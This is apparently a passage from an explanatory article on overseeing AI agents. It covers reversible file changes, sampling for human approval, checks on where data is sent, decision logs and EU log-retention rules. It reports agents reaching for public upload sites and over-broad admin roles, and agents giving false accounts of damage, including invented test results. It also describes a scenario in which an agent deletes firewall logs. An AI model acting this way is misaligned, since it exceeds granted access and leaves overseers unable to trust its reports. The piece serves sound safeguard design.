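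In one test, 11 routine commands had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they still awaited the user's decision. On 112 ordinary file tasks, the success rate was 99 percent with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, and average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS.

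The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice. A script also answered the permission requests, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use the final review. Someone who habitually clicks "yes" could still commit the three bad changes. But judging "this command deleted README" is easier than predicting what an obscure command will do. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't recall an email or restore a record in a remote database.

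### One decision in the customer-records job

The retailer can combine these methods so that its employee has only one decision left to make. An administrator gives the agent read-only access to a copy of the database that includes only record numbers, names, addresses and birth dates, and leaves out card numbers, email addresses and order histories. The agent's credential expires that evening.

The agent proposes its 1,200 pairs. Ordinary software then compares the birth dates and removes from the list the 37 pairs where they differ, along with any where a date is missing. If no dates are missing, 1,163 pairs remain. Both Peter Novaks stay in the database without anyone having to notice them. For each remaining pair, the software moves the duplicate record to an archive, from which staff can restore it individually. This needs no approval as long as someone has tested the restore.

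The emails wait in an outbox until the employee decides whether to send them. They tell each customer that the company has combined two accounts, will delete the old one in 30 days, and will restore it if the customer objects. The 30 days start when the employee approves the emails, so if she is on vacation, no one gets an email and the archive stays intact.

Her screen shows the text of the email, the number of recipients, the number of pairs the software excluded, and 20 pairs chosen at random with names, addresses and birth dates. She doesn't need to see what anyone bought. If one match in ten were wrong, the chance that the sample would contain at least one bad pair is

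1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

If one match in 50 were wrong, the sample would have only a 33 percent chance of including a wrong match. The sample can therefore reveal a bad matching rule but will probably miss a rare mistake. The customer has 30 days to report such a mistake. The email should not mention orders or birth dates, because it may reach the wrong person.

### Where confidential data may go

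The same upload command can put a list of 1,200 customers in the retailer's database, where it is routine, or on a public website, where it is a data breach. Software therefore has to check the destination as well as the command.

Anthropic added such a check to the automated reviewer in Claude Code, which looks at whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code. In one case inside the company, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the reviewer blocked the attempt. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command herself.

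An agent's access can also grow as it looks for a way to finish a task. Another employee at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. If the reviewer had not caught the mismatch, the agent could have reached far more confidential data than the task involved.

A company also has to consider what happens to data after the agent has read it. Anthropic's users, for example, can opt in to having their data used for training and analysis. An employee who works from a personal account with that option on may share customer records for uses her employer never agreed to. Deleting the original records later doesn't remove what a model has learned from them.

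Health-insurance law can restrict what patient data is used for. Maryland's 2025 law on AI in utilization review, which checks whether care is medically necessary, bars any use of patient data beyond that review, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. An insurer couldn't reuse the data to target advertisements at customers, for example. It is less clear whether the insurer could use it to improve the review software. Maryland also requires the tools to be open to state inspection and audit, and California and Texas have similar inspection rules.

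### Reconstructing a decision

An inspector who arrives months later needs to know what the person saw, what she chose and what then happened. A record of the retailer's one decision could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | "Remove the duplicates and email the affected customers", with the employee's name and the time |
| Evidence shown | The email text, the 20 sample pairs and the count of 37 excluded pairs |
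| Proposed action | Send this text to 1,163 customers and delete the archived records after 30 days |
| Choice | Approved, with the reviewer's name |
| Time | Request sent at 10:15, answer received at 10:46 |
| Executed action | The mail server accepted 1,161 messages and rejected two |

AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, both times, the operation, the decision and any escalation. It also advises saving the evidence before notifying the reviewer. If a company saves only a link to a customer's record, and someone corrects a birth date the following week, an inspector will see the corrected date and wrongly conclude that the reviewer ignored it.

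The last entry should come from the mail server, because an agent's report may be wrong. In 11 percent of the file-damage cases with a known reaction, the agent gave a false account of what had happened, including invented test results. The recorded times can show that an approval was careless, since nobody can read 20 pairs in two seconds. A gap of 31 minutes is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because she may have been doing something else for most of that time.

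An agent shouldn't be able to edit the record of its own actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They describe a malicious employee who asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs." If the agent's permissions allow both, it deletes the evidence as well as installing the update.

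The same agencies warn that agents' logs can become huge and repetitive, which makes the important parts hard to find. A company can keep a short decision record like the one above and link it to the full technical log.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the maker and the organization using the system monitor it. For systems that identify people remotely, the logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for other systems, so a hiring tool could apparently comply without recording what it showed the recruiter.

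Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum and exception for the systems' makers. Like the EU AI Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these don't apply yet.

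That exception reflects a conflict between limiting personal data and keeping evidence. The GDPR's data minimization principle requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. A complete record of every agent session would contain customers' addresses, private messages and perhaps medical details, creating a second database that someone could steal. But if a hospital deletes the evidence after six months and a patient sues after eight, neither side may be able to establish what the reviewer knew.

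A company can reduce the conflict by keeping only a brief record about each person for the long term. For the Novaks, the two names, the birth dates and the decision to leave the records alone are enough to explain what happened, so the company can delete the agent's full log much sooner. It could also replace a stored document with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents. The fingerprint can confirm that a document produced later is the one the reviewer saw, but no one can recreate the document from it.
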